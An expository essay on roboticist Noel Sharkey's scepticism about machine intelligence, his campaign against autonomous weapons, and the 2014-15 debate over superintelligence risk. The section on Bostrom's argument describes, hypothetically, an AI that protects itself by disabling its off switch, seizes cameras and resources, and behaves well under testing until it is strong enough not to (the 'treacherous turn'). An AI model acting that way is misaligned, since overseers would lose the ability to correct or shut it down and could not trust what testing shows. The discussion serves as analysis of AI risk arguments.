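# Noel Sharkey on superintelligence and autonomous weapons

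## Why Sharkey came to call machine intelligence a myth, up to 2013

Noel Sharkey is an emeritus professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield. He chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for a treaty against weapons that select and kill people on their own. Many people in Britain know him better as the head judge of *Robot Wars*, a television contest in which amateur teams build remote-controlled machines to fight each other. Since about 2007 he has argued that the public worries about clever robots taking over the world when it should worry instead that governments are preparing to hand life-and-death decisions to stupid ones.

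A superintelligence is a machine far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. The singularity is the supposed point at which machines improve themselves so fast that people can no longer follow or control events. An existential threat is something that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. An autonomous weapon, which campaigners call a killer robot, is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. Sharkey often makes three claims together: that AI poses no existential threat, that talk of one distracts from present harms, and that the danger lies in trusting machines that do not understand. Someone could accept the third claim and still reject the first.

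### From the mind to robots

Sharkey spent decades building machines that learn before he called machine intelligence a myth. He left school at 15 hoping to be a rock star and, according to Deutsche Welle's *Global Media Forum* (2009), began thinking about thought after taking LSD in 1968. *Lives Scientific* (2013), a post on the psychology blog Mind Hacks from when BBC Radio 4 interviewed him for *The Life Scientific*, notes that he was also an electrician, a gigging musician and a psychiatric nurse. He then earned a doctorate in experimental psychology and held posts at Yale, Stanford, Essex, Exeter and Sheffield. His biography at ICRAC, the robot arms control committee, lists 22 years as editor-in-chief of *Connection Science*, a journal that began with a focus on neural networks (programs that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units). *Noel Sharkey*, a short biography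 from the International Committee of the Red Cross, mentions early work on neural computing and on genetic algorithms, which breed solutions by mutation and selection.

Sharkey entered the field to find out how his own mind worked. In *Robot Wars*, an interview with the computer science magazine cs4fn from 2007 or earlier, he said that after nearly 40 years he knew no more about it than when he started, though he did know a lot of blind alleys.

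By 2001 Sharkey suspected that robots with minds of their own might be a myth. *A stroll through the worlds of robots and animals* (Ziemke and Sharkey, 2001) discusses a robot that follows a male cricket's calling song, as a female cricket does to mate. Nobody supposes the robot intends to mate, so its behaviour means something only to the person watching. Ziemke and Sharkey traced the difference to origins. An animal grows from a single cell that already maintains itself, and it goes on maintaining itself until it dies. A robot starts as parts and a program, and even if its controller has learned or evolved, a designer started that process and decides whether it worked. They concluded that nobody can put autonomy into a system from outside, and that the attempt to do so through self-organisation was "doomed to fail".

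A companion paper of the same year took up Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do sums by tapping a hoof but was picking up cues from its audience. As Baxter (2007) summarised it in *Mechanistic and Phenomenal Embodiment*, Sharkey and Ziemke saw the same mistake in people who watch a small robot steer towards a lamp and away from a wall, and report that it likes light and doesn't want to hurt itself. They restricted their conclusion to the technology of the day. It concerns whose purposes a machine serves, not how well it performs, so it is compatible with the fact that the cricket robot finds the cricket.

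### The argument from natural magic

In *Artificial intelligence and natural magic*, which appeared online in 2007, Sharkey and Amanda Sharkey, his wife and frequent co-author, extended the idea of the observer's mistake to the whole field. They begin with people's tendency to attribute minds to things that move or talk, which Sharkey calls zoomorphism. He is prone to it himself. He told cs4fn that his favourite moment on *Robot Wars* came in a children's edition, when a robot whose wheels had stopped turning used its lifting spikes like crutches "to hobble round" and evaded the house robots for twenty minutes. Any cunning belonged to the child holding the remote control, but it is hard to tell the story without making the robot sound like a wounded animal.

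The Sharkeys drew experimental evidence from Hiroshi Ishiguro, a Japanese roboticist who builds androids, robots made to look like people. Ishiguro showed people an android for two seconds. Most took it for a human when it moved, but most noticed that it was an android when it kept still. Movement evidently contributed a great deal to the mistake. But two seconds is a short time, and the test measures whether people mistake an android for a human. The Sharkeys worry about people who know they are dealing with a machine and still credit it with a mind.

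Designers have long exploited the habit. "Natural magic" is the old name for producing wonders by trick and illusion, and Sharkey traces the practice back to Hero of Alexandria, who by his account made the first programmable robot in AD 60. In a later interview, quoted in Futurismic's *The dangerous dream of artificial intelligence*, he said the same tradition includes modern robots that recognise emotions and move silicone faces to show empathy, and programs that search a database for a sentence to fit the conversation. He did not object to the tricks themselves, and thought the field might move faster if AI researchers accepted the role of trickster and were honest about it.

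The press then builds a myth on the trick, and the Sharkeys' example is Televox. Roy Wensley, an engineer at the American company Westinghouse, designed it in the 1920s so that a dispatcher could work the switches of a distant electrical substation. IEEE Spectrum's *Elektro the Motoman Had the Biggest Brain at the 1939 World's Fair* describes how it worked. A unit on the dispatcher's desk used tuning-fork oscillators to send coded tones down an ordinary telephone line. At the other end, a second unit lifted the receiver, interpreted the tones, and opened or closed the right switch. The device never had true voice control. According to *1927*, an entry on the robot-history site cyberneticzoo, Wensley originally tuned the three tones to 600, 900 and 1,400 hertz, within the range of the human voice, because telephone networks carried that range.

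Televox was a remote switch. Yet by the end of December 1927 a New Zealand newspaper was calling it *A Mechanical "Man"* (Manawatu Herald, 1927) and looking forward to the day when a housewife would use it to regulate her home and order the meals, arriving for dinner at the same time as her husband. The following March the Otago Witness, in *Recently-Developed "Artificial Man"* (1928), printed a photograph of the "artificial man", which could start the furnace, turn out the light or do "almost any other task" when tones reached its "electrical brain". The furnace and the light are believable enough, since a switch can control both. The myth begins with "almost any other task", which turns a machine that does a few things on command into one that could do anything, presumably because it has a brain.

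In the final step, researchers and military planners come to believe the myth too. "The military have a strange view of AI based on science fiction," Sharkey said in Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009), adding that he had learned of the threat in early 2007 and spent six months reading US Air Force plans. The 2007 paper ends with the prospect that people will trust machines with lethal force because they imagine an intelligence that isn't there. Sharkey made his legal and technical case against such weapons separately. Televox is weak support for this step, because it shows how newspapers misread a relay box in the 1920s, and air force planners may not make the same mistake. They could want autonomous weapons for speed or cost without believing the myth.

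The Sharkeys left open whether machines could ever be intelligent. Their argument doesn't depend on the answer, because it concerns what people wrongly believe about the machines they already have. Sharkey was similarly careful in April 2007, when he chaired a London debate on rights for robots. In a release from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, *What will the next 50 years bring in robotics research?* (2007), he said that some researchers expected conscious robots in 50 years or more and others thought the idea a fairytale. His concern was that robots might be making decisions that affect people's lives much sooner.

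*Robot future poses hard questions*, the BBC's report on the same event, quoted him on robots with water cannons at a miners' strike and on big hospitals where machines look after the old. Alan Winfield, another roboticist on the panel, already made a different form of the distraction claim that day, calling concerns about robot rights "just a distraction" from the question of how far society was prepared to trust autonomous robots.

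### "Why AI is a dangerous dream"

Two years later Sharkey went much further in public. Nic Fleming interviewed him for *New Scientist*. The introduction, which the engineering site GlobalSpec reposted under its original title, *Why AI is a Dangerous Dream* (2009), presents him as a former believer who now considers AI "a dangerous myth".

The fairy tales this time were the predictions of Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had argued in his book *Mind Children* that robots would supersede humanity. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books complained that he treated it as almost a foregone conclusion that a big enough computer could do whatever brains do when people think. Kurzweil, an American inventor, expected people to become machines within the lifetimes of most of those now living. "We will be software, not hardware," he wrote, in a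 line quoted by another review in the same magazine. His prediction also depends on Moravec's premise, since a person can hardly become software unless software can be a mind.

Sharkey challenged that premise. He told Fleming that the idea that the mind is computational is "merely an assumption, not a truth", and that believers defend it with almost religious arguments. They ask what else the mind could be, and whether he thinks it is supernatural. Sharkey argued that the mind could be physical and still be something that "cannot be recreated by a computer".

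World of Weird Things' *artificial intelligence gets a reality check* (2009), a sympathetic commentary, includes other parts of the interview. Sharkey said that, from developments to date, he would have to conclude that machines were not capable of intelligence in the animal sense, because the intelligence belonged to the person who designed the algorithms. He saw no reason why robots would "want" to take over, since they have no will or desire. He still considered belief in the myth dangerous, because it would speed the arrival of a world in which unfeeling machines fight wars, police the streets and care for the vulnerable.

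He had already given a fuller version of the argument about computation to cs4fn. In ordinary science, he said, a theorist proposes a test strong enough to prove the theory false. The founders of AI instead argued in principle that people are machines whose minds compute, that a computer can compute anything computable, and that a computer can therefore have a mind. Sharkey replied that there was no evidence that minds work like computers. He also accused colleagues of circular reasoning when they said that they were machines and could think, so machines must be able to think.

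That last charge is slightly wrong. "I am a machine, I think, so some machine can think" is a good argument. Its weakness is that "machine" here means any physical mechanism, brains included, so the conclusion doesn't extend to digital computers without a further premise. Sharkey is right that this premise needs evidence. But if brains are physical and brains think, then at least one kind of physical system can think, and nothing he says rules out people building another, even if it had to be made of living tissue.

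### How much the doubt about computation can support

Critics answered at once. In Thinking as Profession's *Noel Sharkey on AI* (2009), a blogger objected that the computational theory of mind is based on evidence, as any good theory is, and that a computer with enough power and a good enough model can simulate any physical system. The blogger conceded that a simulated rainstorm can't make anyone wet, but argued that a simulated abacus performs real calculations and a simulated chess player can really beat you. Readers of a web forum about rationality and AI raised the same objection and asked what Sharkey thought the mind was, if not a computation. One compared him to the people who declared in 1903 that heavier-than-air flight was impossible. The comparison proves little, since many sceptics about other machines have turned out to be right.

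A commenter on the blog defended Sharkey, arguing that people may criticise a theory without having a better one. The commenter also pointed out that Sharkey had said "recreated", while the blogger had answered a claim about simulation, and a computer can simulate gravity without creating any. Both points are fair, but they leave open whether a mind is more like a rainstorm, which a computer can simulate without producing rain, or more like an abacus, which a computer can simulate and get real arithmetic done.

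Nobody knew whether a simulation of consciousness would be conscious. Intellectual work seems more like calculating on an abacus, because a simulated result is a real one. If a program simulates a mathematician writing out a valid proof, the proof is valid whether or not anything inside the program understood it. Superintelligence is a matter of how well a machine does such work. The distinction was already familiar. When Kurzweil debated the computer scientist David Gelernter at MIT in 2006, the question was whether people could build conscious machines or only "super-intelligent robotic 'zombies'", which behave cleverly but experience nothing, according to KurzweilAI's *Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness* (2006). Sharkey's doubts are a reason to question whether machines could be conscious, but they hardly bear on whether machines could be superintelligent.

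Sharkey's doubts do not show that superintelligence is a myth. The possibility that no computer can recreate the mind is a reason to distrust Kurzweil's confidence, especially his dates. To show that superintelligence is a myth, Sharkey would also have to show that computers really can't recreate the mind, and that superhuman intellectual work depends on the part they can't recreate. He offered no argument for the second step. His remark about machines not "wanting" anything has a similar gap, since a machine might do harm in pursuit of a goal that people gave it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed this possibility into a full argument.

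Sharkey's best reply concerns the burden of proof. In an essay for the BBC, *Alan Turing* (2012), he complained that some proponents of AI still expect sceptics to prove intelligent machines impossible. He likened this to asking someone to disprove Bertrand Russell's teapot, which supposedly orbits the sun and is too small to see. Placing the burden of proof on those who make a claim seems right for science, but it works less well for dangers. The teapot would be harmless if it existed, whereas a small chance of catastrophe can justify some precaution long before anyone has proved that it will happen.

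The same essay is hard to reconcile with his earlier work. He recommended the Turing Test, in which a program tries to pass for a person in written conversation, as a useful way to chart the progress of AI, and thought in 2012 that passing it was still a long way off. But the test judges a machine only by how an observer interprets its behaviour, which is what the Clever Hans paper had warned against. Perhaps he meant the test only as a measure of performance. If so, he was allowing that performance could keep improving whether or not machines had minds.

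Sharkey's position was easier to defend in the Radio 4 interview of early 2013, which was about the mind itself. Mind Hacks reported that he talked about how the field's approach had changed during his career and where it fell short in capturing the human mind. His worry about weapons depends on even fewer assumptions. He had told Times Higher Education in 2009 that the danger was people giving "dumb" machines the capacity to kill, and a machine can be too dumb for that job whether or not the brain is a computer.

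## The case against letting weapons choose their targets, 2007 to 2014

Sharkey took his case against autonomous weapons to his own profession as well as to the public. In *Automated Killers and the Computing Profession* (2007), he told computer scientists that their research was already going into killing machines. South Korea and Israel had armed robots guarding their borders, and the United States had more than 4,000 robots in Iraq. Most of the American robots did jobs like prodding suspected roadside bombs, and if a robot carried a weapon, a person decided when to fire it. Sharkey objected to plans to remove people from that decision.

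The plans had practical reasons behind them. Sharkey explained in *Killing Made Easy* (2012) that remote-controlled machines are expensive and need large support crews, and that one soldier can't steer several at once. The US forces wanted a single soldier to launch a large robot attack from the ground and the air, which is possible only if the robots mostly run themselves. In a 2009 plan, the US Air Force expected people to move from being "in the loop", where they make each decision, to being "on the loop", where they monitor a machine that reacts in a fraction of a second. Sharkey's *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting* (2010) describes full autonomy as the last stage.

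### Telling fighters from civilians

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, a rule called discrimination or distinction. The law also protects combatants who are wounded or have surrendered. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines civilians only as people outside certain listed categories of combatant. It requires that anyone whose status is in doubt be considered a civilian.

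Sharkey argued in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012) that robots could not meet this duty. Their cameras, lasers and heat sensors might establish that something was human but little else, and British teenagers were already beating surveillance cameras by wearing hoods. A computer would also need a precise definition of a civilian, which the law doesn't supply. *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (2009) had already pointed out that the instruction "if civilian, do not shoot" is no use without such a definition. Even with good sensors and a definition, a robot would lack the common sense to understand a scene such as children forced to carry empty rifles.

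He expected robots to manage limited discrimination in narrow circumstances within fifty years. He suspected that human-level discrimination might be "computationally intractable", meaning that no computer could do it in a practical amount of time. In a footnote, he admitted that some unforeseen event could change his mind.

The argument from definitions is the weakest part of Sharkey's case. As he knew from his own research, a neural network learns from examples without a written definition. Computers can recognise cats even though nobody has written a definition of a cat that a computer could use. Civilians are harder to recognise, because somebody has to label the examples correctly, and the right label may depend on facts that the picture doesn't show.

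Sharkey had better evidence in weapons already in service. The Israeli Harpy circles until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database and dives on the radar if it isn't friendly. It can't distinguish a radar at an anti-aircraft site from one on a school roof. The American BLU-108 releases four warheads that seek hot objects such as vehicles, so over a town it would destroy buses and cars. Sharkey accepted that the BLU-108 was lawful, but only because a person judges where to drop it. Its warheads also stay within about 820 feet, whereas a roaming robot is limited only by its fuel. He therefore objected to machines that search widely on their own, but allowed that a robot confined to a small "kill box" might legally count as a kind of bombing.

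J. S. Canning, an engineer with the US Navy, proposed as a compromise that machines target only other machines. Sharkey replied that you can rarely hit a weapon without hitting the person who holds it. He also imagined a robot killing a little girl who had held out her ice cream to offer the robot a taste.

### Weighing lives against advantage

The principle of proportionality bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Sharkey divided it into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to choose and aim a weapon so as to limit the damage, and the US military already used software called bugsplat for this. In his example, the software picks a bomb that kills 50 of the 200 children near a target instead of all of them. The hard problem is to decide whether to attack at all. There is no common unit for comparing the death of an insurgent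 with the deaths of children, so nobody can tell a machine how to make the comparison.

The calculation also has to include the chance that the intelligence is wrong. CIA drone operators in Afghanistan once thought a man was Osama bin Laden and killed three people, who were reportedly local men looking for scrap metal. In Vietnam, officials put names on an American assassination list to erase gambling debts.

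People made both of those mistakes, as Sharkey acknowledged in the drone case, so the mistakes are weak evidence that people should keep choosing the targets. He also accepted that commanders have no objective measure and decide by judgement. If so, lacking one isn't enough to disqualify a machine. Above all, he wanted the judgement to be made by someone who could be held accountable for it.

### Who answers, and who starts the war

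The philosopher Robert Sparrow had asked in *Killer Robots* (2007) whom to hold responsible when an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity. Sharkey took up the question and wrote that punishing the robot would be as pointless as threatening to break the door off a washing machine that leaves stains. The commander who sent the robot might blame the programmer, who might blame the manufacturer, and any of them might claim that the enemy had tampered with it.

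Two legal scholars, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, replied that trials after the event are only one way of enforcing the laws of war, and that insisting on them could block machines that would spare civilians. Sharkey answered that without accountability to enforce the law, many more civilians could be in danger. He seems right about the danger, but lawmakers could close the gap in accountability by making the commander who launches a weapon answerable for whatever it does. Sharkey thought this unfair to a commander who couldn't have known about a fault in the program. It might be, but a commander who faces that risk will think harder before launching.

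His last argument is that these weapons could lead to wars that might otherwise not happen. Since Vietnam, the sight of coffins coming home has restrained American governments, and a country that sends robots loses fewer soldiers. Other countries would then build their own. Sharkey expected the weapons to arrive piecemeal and with little warning, and in 2011 he complained that states were adopting robotic weapons without discussing how their many complex algorithms would interact. Rival armies keep their programs secret, so they can hardly test them against each other beforehand, and two machines could escalate a border incident before anyone understood it.

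The point about coffins applies equally to cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones. Autonomy adds scale, since one soldier could start an attack that used to take hundreds. This argument is speculative, but it doesn't depend on the machines being stupid.

### A man with a rifle at a funeral

Sharkey gives insurgents burying their dead as one example of when not to shoot. Suppose a man with a rifle is at a funeral, and a drone flies over. Its sensors detect a warm object the size of a person, a long thin shape that matches a rifle, a position on the map and several dozen other warm objects close together. Good software might add a high probability that the shape is a rifle.

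Someone would need to know who the man is for an attack to be lawful. He might be a fighter, a farmer who takes his gun everywhere, or a cousin of the dead man who means to fire a salute. The rifle doesn't show which, and while the doubt lasts he counts as a civilian. Even if he is an insurgent commander, the mourners around him may not be insurgents. Someone has to weigh their lives against what his death would achieve, and consider that attacking a funeral could turn the whole district against the attackers. If the man was only the cousin, someone has to answer for the decision, because a log showing a score above a threshold can't be held responsible.

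Something similar happened in Afghanistan in July 2006. CBS News reported that American forces watched a large group of Taliban insurgents and considered attacking. After watching for a long time, they decided that the group was in a cemetery and was probably holding a funeral. According to NBC, officers had wanted to fire a drone's missiles, but the rules of engagement barred attacks on cemeteries.

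The episode supports Sharkey's case less than it seems to, because cemeteries can be mapped and a programmer can easily forbid a machine to fire inside one. A robot with that rule would have held its fire, and would have had no desire to attack. But if the mourners had gathered in a village street, the rule would not have applied, and somebody would have had to recognise a funeral and understand why it mattered.

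### Five levels of control

Governments tended to answer such worries by promising that a human would stay in the loop. In *Losing control of our humanity* (2014), Sharkey and Maya Brehm, a consultant to the British group Article 36, pointed out that this could mean as little as pressing a button to begin an attack. They adapted a five-level scale from research on how people supervise machines. Sharkey used the scale again in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) and judged its levels the same way.

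| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | The ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
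| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks with no person involved | Unacceptable |

Sharkey draws the line between levels 2 and 3, rejecting level 3 even though a human must approve each attack. His objection comes from psychology. People use both fast, automatic reasoning and slow, deliberate reasoning, and the fast kind suppresses doubt, invents intentions and ignores missing evidence. Someone who sees a man firing a rifle may immediately take him for an enemy, when a quick look around would show that he is shooting at a wolf among his goats. If a computer has already labelled the man a target, the operator is even less likely to look, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

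Sharkey cited an experiment by the engineer M. L. Cummings, who studied an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators at level 3 became significantly less accurate. His example for level 4 was the Patriot air-defence system, which gave its operators little time to veto an attack and shot down a British and an American aircraft in the Iraq war, killing three airmen. Level 4 also reverses the legal presumption about doubt, because the attack goes ahead unless somebody objects.

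The Cummings result is good evidence that human approval can become a formality. It doesn't show that level 3 kills more civilians overall, since that depends on how often the computer is wrong and how often an unaided person would be. Level 1 is also very demanding. The operator must have full awareness of the target area at the moment of attack, notice any change, take an active part, have time to think and be able to call the attack off. Much ordinary artillery fire would fail this standard if it were applied strictly. By 2018 Sharkey was listing these as the conditions for "meaningful human control", the demand that a person with enough time and information decide on each attack.

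### Arkin's better soldier

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose research the US Army helped fund, called being human "the weakest point in the kill chain" in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, written in about 2013. He argued that soldiers avenge their friends, panic, and shoot first because they want to live. He thought a robot, which doesn't need to protect itself, could hold its fire when unsure, even if that meant being shot. It could also combine information from more sensors than any person could follow, and report crimes by the soldiers beside it.

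Arkin also pointed out that people under stress bend new information to fit what they already believe, a failing that experts blame for the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Sharkey worried about much the same failing, but he wanted to give the operator more time, while Arkin wanted to hand the decision to a robot that didn't have it. If robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, Arkin argued, there might even be a moral duty to use them. He thought this would happen "not soon and not easily", and at first only in narrow situations in wars between states.

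His laboratory had built a prototype and tested it in simulation. A program called the ethical governor sat between the robot's control system and its weapons. It checked each proposed attack against a store of rules and blocked any that broke a prohibition or that no rule of engagement required. One prohibition, similar to a rule about cemeteries, covered targets near cultural landmarks. If an attack passed, the program searched for the weapon and firing position that would cause the least collateral damage.

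Sharkey's most damaging reply was that the governor depended on another system to identify combatants, and nobody had built one. By itself, the governor could not distinguish between "a granny in a wheelchair and a tank". Arkin agreed that this was a profound problem, but he saw no fundamental scientific barrier to solving it.

Sharkey spent more of his reply on Arkin's vocabulary. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013), which he wrote with the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, borrows its title from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who had warned colleagues against naming parts of their programs after what they hoped the programs would do. Arkin's robot had a variable for guilt, with this rule:

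IF V_guilt > Max_guilt THEN P_l-ethical = ∅

V_guilt is a single number that rises with each perceived ethical violation, which people must report to the robot. Once the number passes the threshold Max_guilt, the set of permitted lethal actions, P_l-ethical, becomes empty and the robot stops firing. Sharkey compared the mechanism to a thermostat and suggested calling it a "weapons disabler".

Sharkey extended the comparison to a care-home owner who turns down the heating to save money, until the authorities make him install a thermostat fixed at a safe temperature. Nobody would call the thermostat ethical, but it does keep the residents warm. Arkin could likewise drop the words "guilt" and "humane" and still claim that a well-programmed robot would kill fewer civilians than a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier. Sharkey partly conceded this in *Killing Made Easy*, where he wrote that the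 real value of Arkin's work would be in adding safety constraints to armed robots. He preferred to spend the money on better training and supervision for soldiers, which is sensible, but an army could do both.

### What better machines would change

Arkin's claim is about the future, and Sharkey's objections about sensors and definitions would not survive if the engineers succeeded. General-purpose AI models can now look at a clear photograph of a funeral and explain why soldiers shouldn't fire on it, which is already more common sense than Sharkey expected from robots by the 2060s. A grainy video feed from a war in which the enemy is trying to fool the program is much harder to interpret, so these objections have weakened but not disappeared. Sharkey and Brehm argued that better recognition would still not enable a machine to judge whether the attack as a whole was permissible. That is true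 of software that only matches shapes, but less obviously true of a system that can also take in orders, maps and intelligence reports.

The argument from proportionality would still hold in part if the machines improved. A machine may come to predict civilian deaths better than any staff officer, but deciding how many deaths are acceptable still requires a judgment. The accountability argument doesn't depend on how well the machines perform, and new law would do more to address it than new software. The argument that autonomous weapons make wars easier to start gets stronger as the machines improve, because a government is more tempted to use robots that win quickly without losing any of its soldiers than robots that might embarrass it by confusing a school bus with a tank. Sharkey put most of his effort into the argument about discrimination, which progress in AI could weaken most.

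### From a committee to a campaign

In 2009 Sharkey founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with Sparrow, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosopher Peter Asaro. According to a statement from its 2010 Berlin workshop, at least one human being must be personally responsible and legally accountable for such decisions in war. In ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* (2012), Mark Gubrud, a member, acknowledged that the committee did not claim law, philosophy or science could prove its belief: "We declared a new principle." Progress in engineering can't refute such a principle, though a government can reject it.

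Sharkey wanted a total ban, modelled on the treaties on landmines and cluster bombs, which coalitions of campaign groups had won. The United States, Russia and China had stayed out of both treaties, but he noted in 2012 that there had been little substantial use of the weapons since. The use of both weapons in the war in Ukraine has made his example much less encouraging.

Support grew quickly at the end of 2012. That November, Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* made a similar case, arguing that a soldier has to understand people's intentions to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening enemy, and that a robot could not understand them. In an article quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *Say no to killer robots*, Sharkey also appealed to engineers, as the people who knew "just how limited machines can be", to demand a ban.

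In April 2013 an international coalition launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. It called for a ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, but not on driverless vehicles or other robots. A month later Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for a moratorium. Arkin supported the moratorium, though he still thought an outright ban was premature.

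## The dispute with Hawking, Musk and Bostrom, 2014 and 2015

While Sharkey was campaigning for a ban on killer robots, better-known people were making the fear of superintelligence respectable. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, about how machines might surpass people and why that could end in disaster. That October Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, told a symposium at MIT that AI was "our biggest existential threat". His most widely repeated remark compared AI to a conjuring gone wrong, as reported in Fortune's *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (2014). He also wanted governments to start regulating AI, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?*, and said that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" beside what was possible.

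The physicist Stephen Hawking followed on 2 December. When a BBC reporter asked him about the new software that guesses his next word, he replied that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". In the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he predicted that such a machine would redesign itself ever faster, while slow biological evolution held people back. That spring, he and several other scientists had written in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last.

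Musk and Hawking mostly gave conclusions. The reasoning was in Bostrom's book, which Musk had cited but few commentators seem to have read. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, complains that people echoed or dismissed Musk without looking at his source, reducing the debate to whether they liked the word "AI". MIRI studies the risk that Bostrom describes, so it had a stake in the debate, but the complaint seems fair.

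### Bostrom's argument

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, set out a short version of the case in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. With some details from Bostrom's book, it goes like this:

1. People will eventually build machines far more capable than themselves at nearly all intellectual work.
2. Such a machine will make and carry out plans in pursuit of a goal, and being clever doesn't make the goal a good one. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Since nobody can state human values precisely, the designers will probably get the goal at least partly wrong.
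3. Nearly every goal is easier to reach for a machine that stays switched on and has more computers, energy and materials. A capable planner will therefore tend to protect itself and acquire resources, whatever its goal is.
4. If the machine is far better at planning than the people who built it, they may be unable to stop it or correct it.

One of Muehlhauser's example goals is detecting potential terrorists around the globe. Suppose engineers give a superintelligent system only that goal. It would detect more of them with more cameras and computers, and none once somebody switched it off. It would therefore rate a plan higher if the plan included taking over the cameras and disabling the switch. The machine wouldn't need to hate anyone or feel anything to do this. Muehlhauser thought that a machine probably wouldn't "wake up" or turn malicious, and that people who imagine this are treating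 it too much like a person. Sharkey had been making the same complaint since 2007.

The argument has gaps. A goal can be partly wrong without being catastrophic, and engineers test machines before trusting them. Bostrom answers the second point with what he calls the treacherous turn, in which a machine clever enough to foresee the test would behave well until it was strong enough not to need to. That could happen, but if good behaviour is no evidence of good goals, it's hard to say what evidence could reassure anyone. Sharkey's teapot complaint, that believers make sceptics prove a negative, applies better here than anywhere else.

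### What Sharkey said, and what others said for him

Few replies by Sharkey to Hawking, Musk or Bostrom can be dated to 2014 or 2015, and none of those addresses the steps in Bostrom's argument. *Robots will not take over the world* (Wieland, 2015) quotes Sharkey as saying there is "no evidence that machines will ever overtake us or gain sentience", but he said this in a 2009 *New Scientist* interview, so it was not a reply to any of the three.

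Sharkey spoke to the BBC for an article by Jane Wakefield, probably in 2015, that asked whether people need to fear AI. According to Stanford CIS's *Intelligent Machines*, the article opens in 2050 with a sentient machine that wants to vote and to procreate. In the passage reproduced in Afflictor's *In The Long Run, There Is A Lot To Worry About*, Sharkey talked about weapons. He called it "the ultimate human indignity to have a machine kill you", dismissed as "extremely blinkered" the idea that sending machines saves soldiers' lives, and repeated his warning about what could happen when rival robots met. He was telling people to fear weapons instead, which is milder than telling them that superintelligence is impossible.

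Other British academics attacked the warnings more directly. Alan Winfield, the roboticist who had called robot rights a distraction in 2007, now said the same of the singularity. In *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis*, Winfield (2014) asked readers to imagine someone who supposes that faster-than-light travel will arrive within a century and then describes the nightmares that could follow. By the end, readers would want to stop the research and forget about climate change. He thought worry about the singularity similarly distracted people from climate change and bioterrorism. The analogy is unfair in one respect, because physicists have strong reasons to think that nothing can travel faster than light, but nobody has a comparable reason to think that human intelligence is the upper limit.

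In *Artificial intelligence*, a comment for The Observer, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2015) disliked talk of AI taking over because AI "just makes us smarter" and isn't something alien. She thought the question was whether people could keep regulating themselves, as they have to do with nuclear weapons. Her view describes AI as a tool well enough, but Bostrom worries about a system that is no longer a tool.

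Sharkey's best-developed argument is that people overrate the machines they already have. This doesn't answer Bostrom, whose argument starts with what somebody may build later. A crowd in 1927 could be completely wrong about what the Televox switch could do, and a later machine could still do everything the crowd imagined.

The argument weakens some of the evidence for the first step. Muehlhauser cited a survey in which the most-cited living AI scientists strongly expected machines to match typical people in most professions within the century. If researchers are as prone as anyone to see minds in their programs, their forecasts may be too optimistic. But Muehlhauser had already advised against relying on the survey, because people who are good at building AI aren't necessarily good at long-range forecasting.

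The survey is better evidence against another objection of the time, that only outsiders were worried. According to Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, critics first said that only internet cranks believed in the danger, and after Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates had spoken up, they said that no real expert did. The scientists in the survey thought good outcomes more likely, but they still gave "existential catastrophe" an average probability of 8 per cent if such machines arrived.

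### Whether a distant danger can wait

The French news agency AFP asked several experts about Hawking's warning and found them divided (Ingham and Mollard, 2014, *Artificial intelligence*). Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI expert in Paris, called it "over the top" and said Hawking had no data. Tony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, thought full AI was many decades off, partly because robots lacked the common sense to cope with messy places. Allan Tucker of Brunel University doubted that engineers could easily give a machine the drive to survive that evolution has given people. Bostrom's third step is a reply to Tucker's objection. He argues that no one has to install the drive, because staying switched on is useful for nearly any task.

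Bostrom told AFP that the threat wasn't immediate, since military drones, driverless cars and factory robots were still under human control. But he thought that machine intelligence would "eventually surpass biological intelligence", and that the transition would bring serious existential risks. So he and Sharkey agreed about the machines of 2014 more than the headlines suggested. Sharkey was more alarmed about the near future, because he thought governments were about to remove human control from drones.

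Muehlhauser replied that the case for working on the danger in 2014 had never depended on its arriving soon. He and Bostrom both expected human-level machines later than most AI scientists did. They wanted to start early because making such machines safe would probably take decades of research and international coordination, as with climate change. He admitted that the problem might be easy, or that countries might solve it together when it came closer, as they did when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

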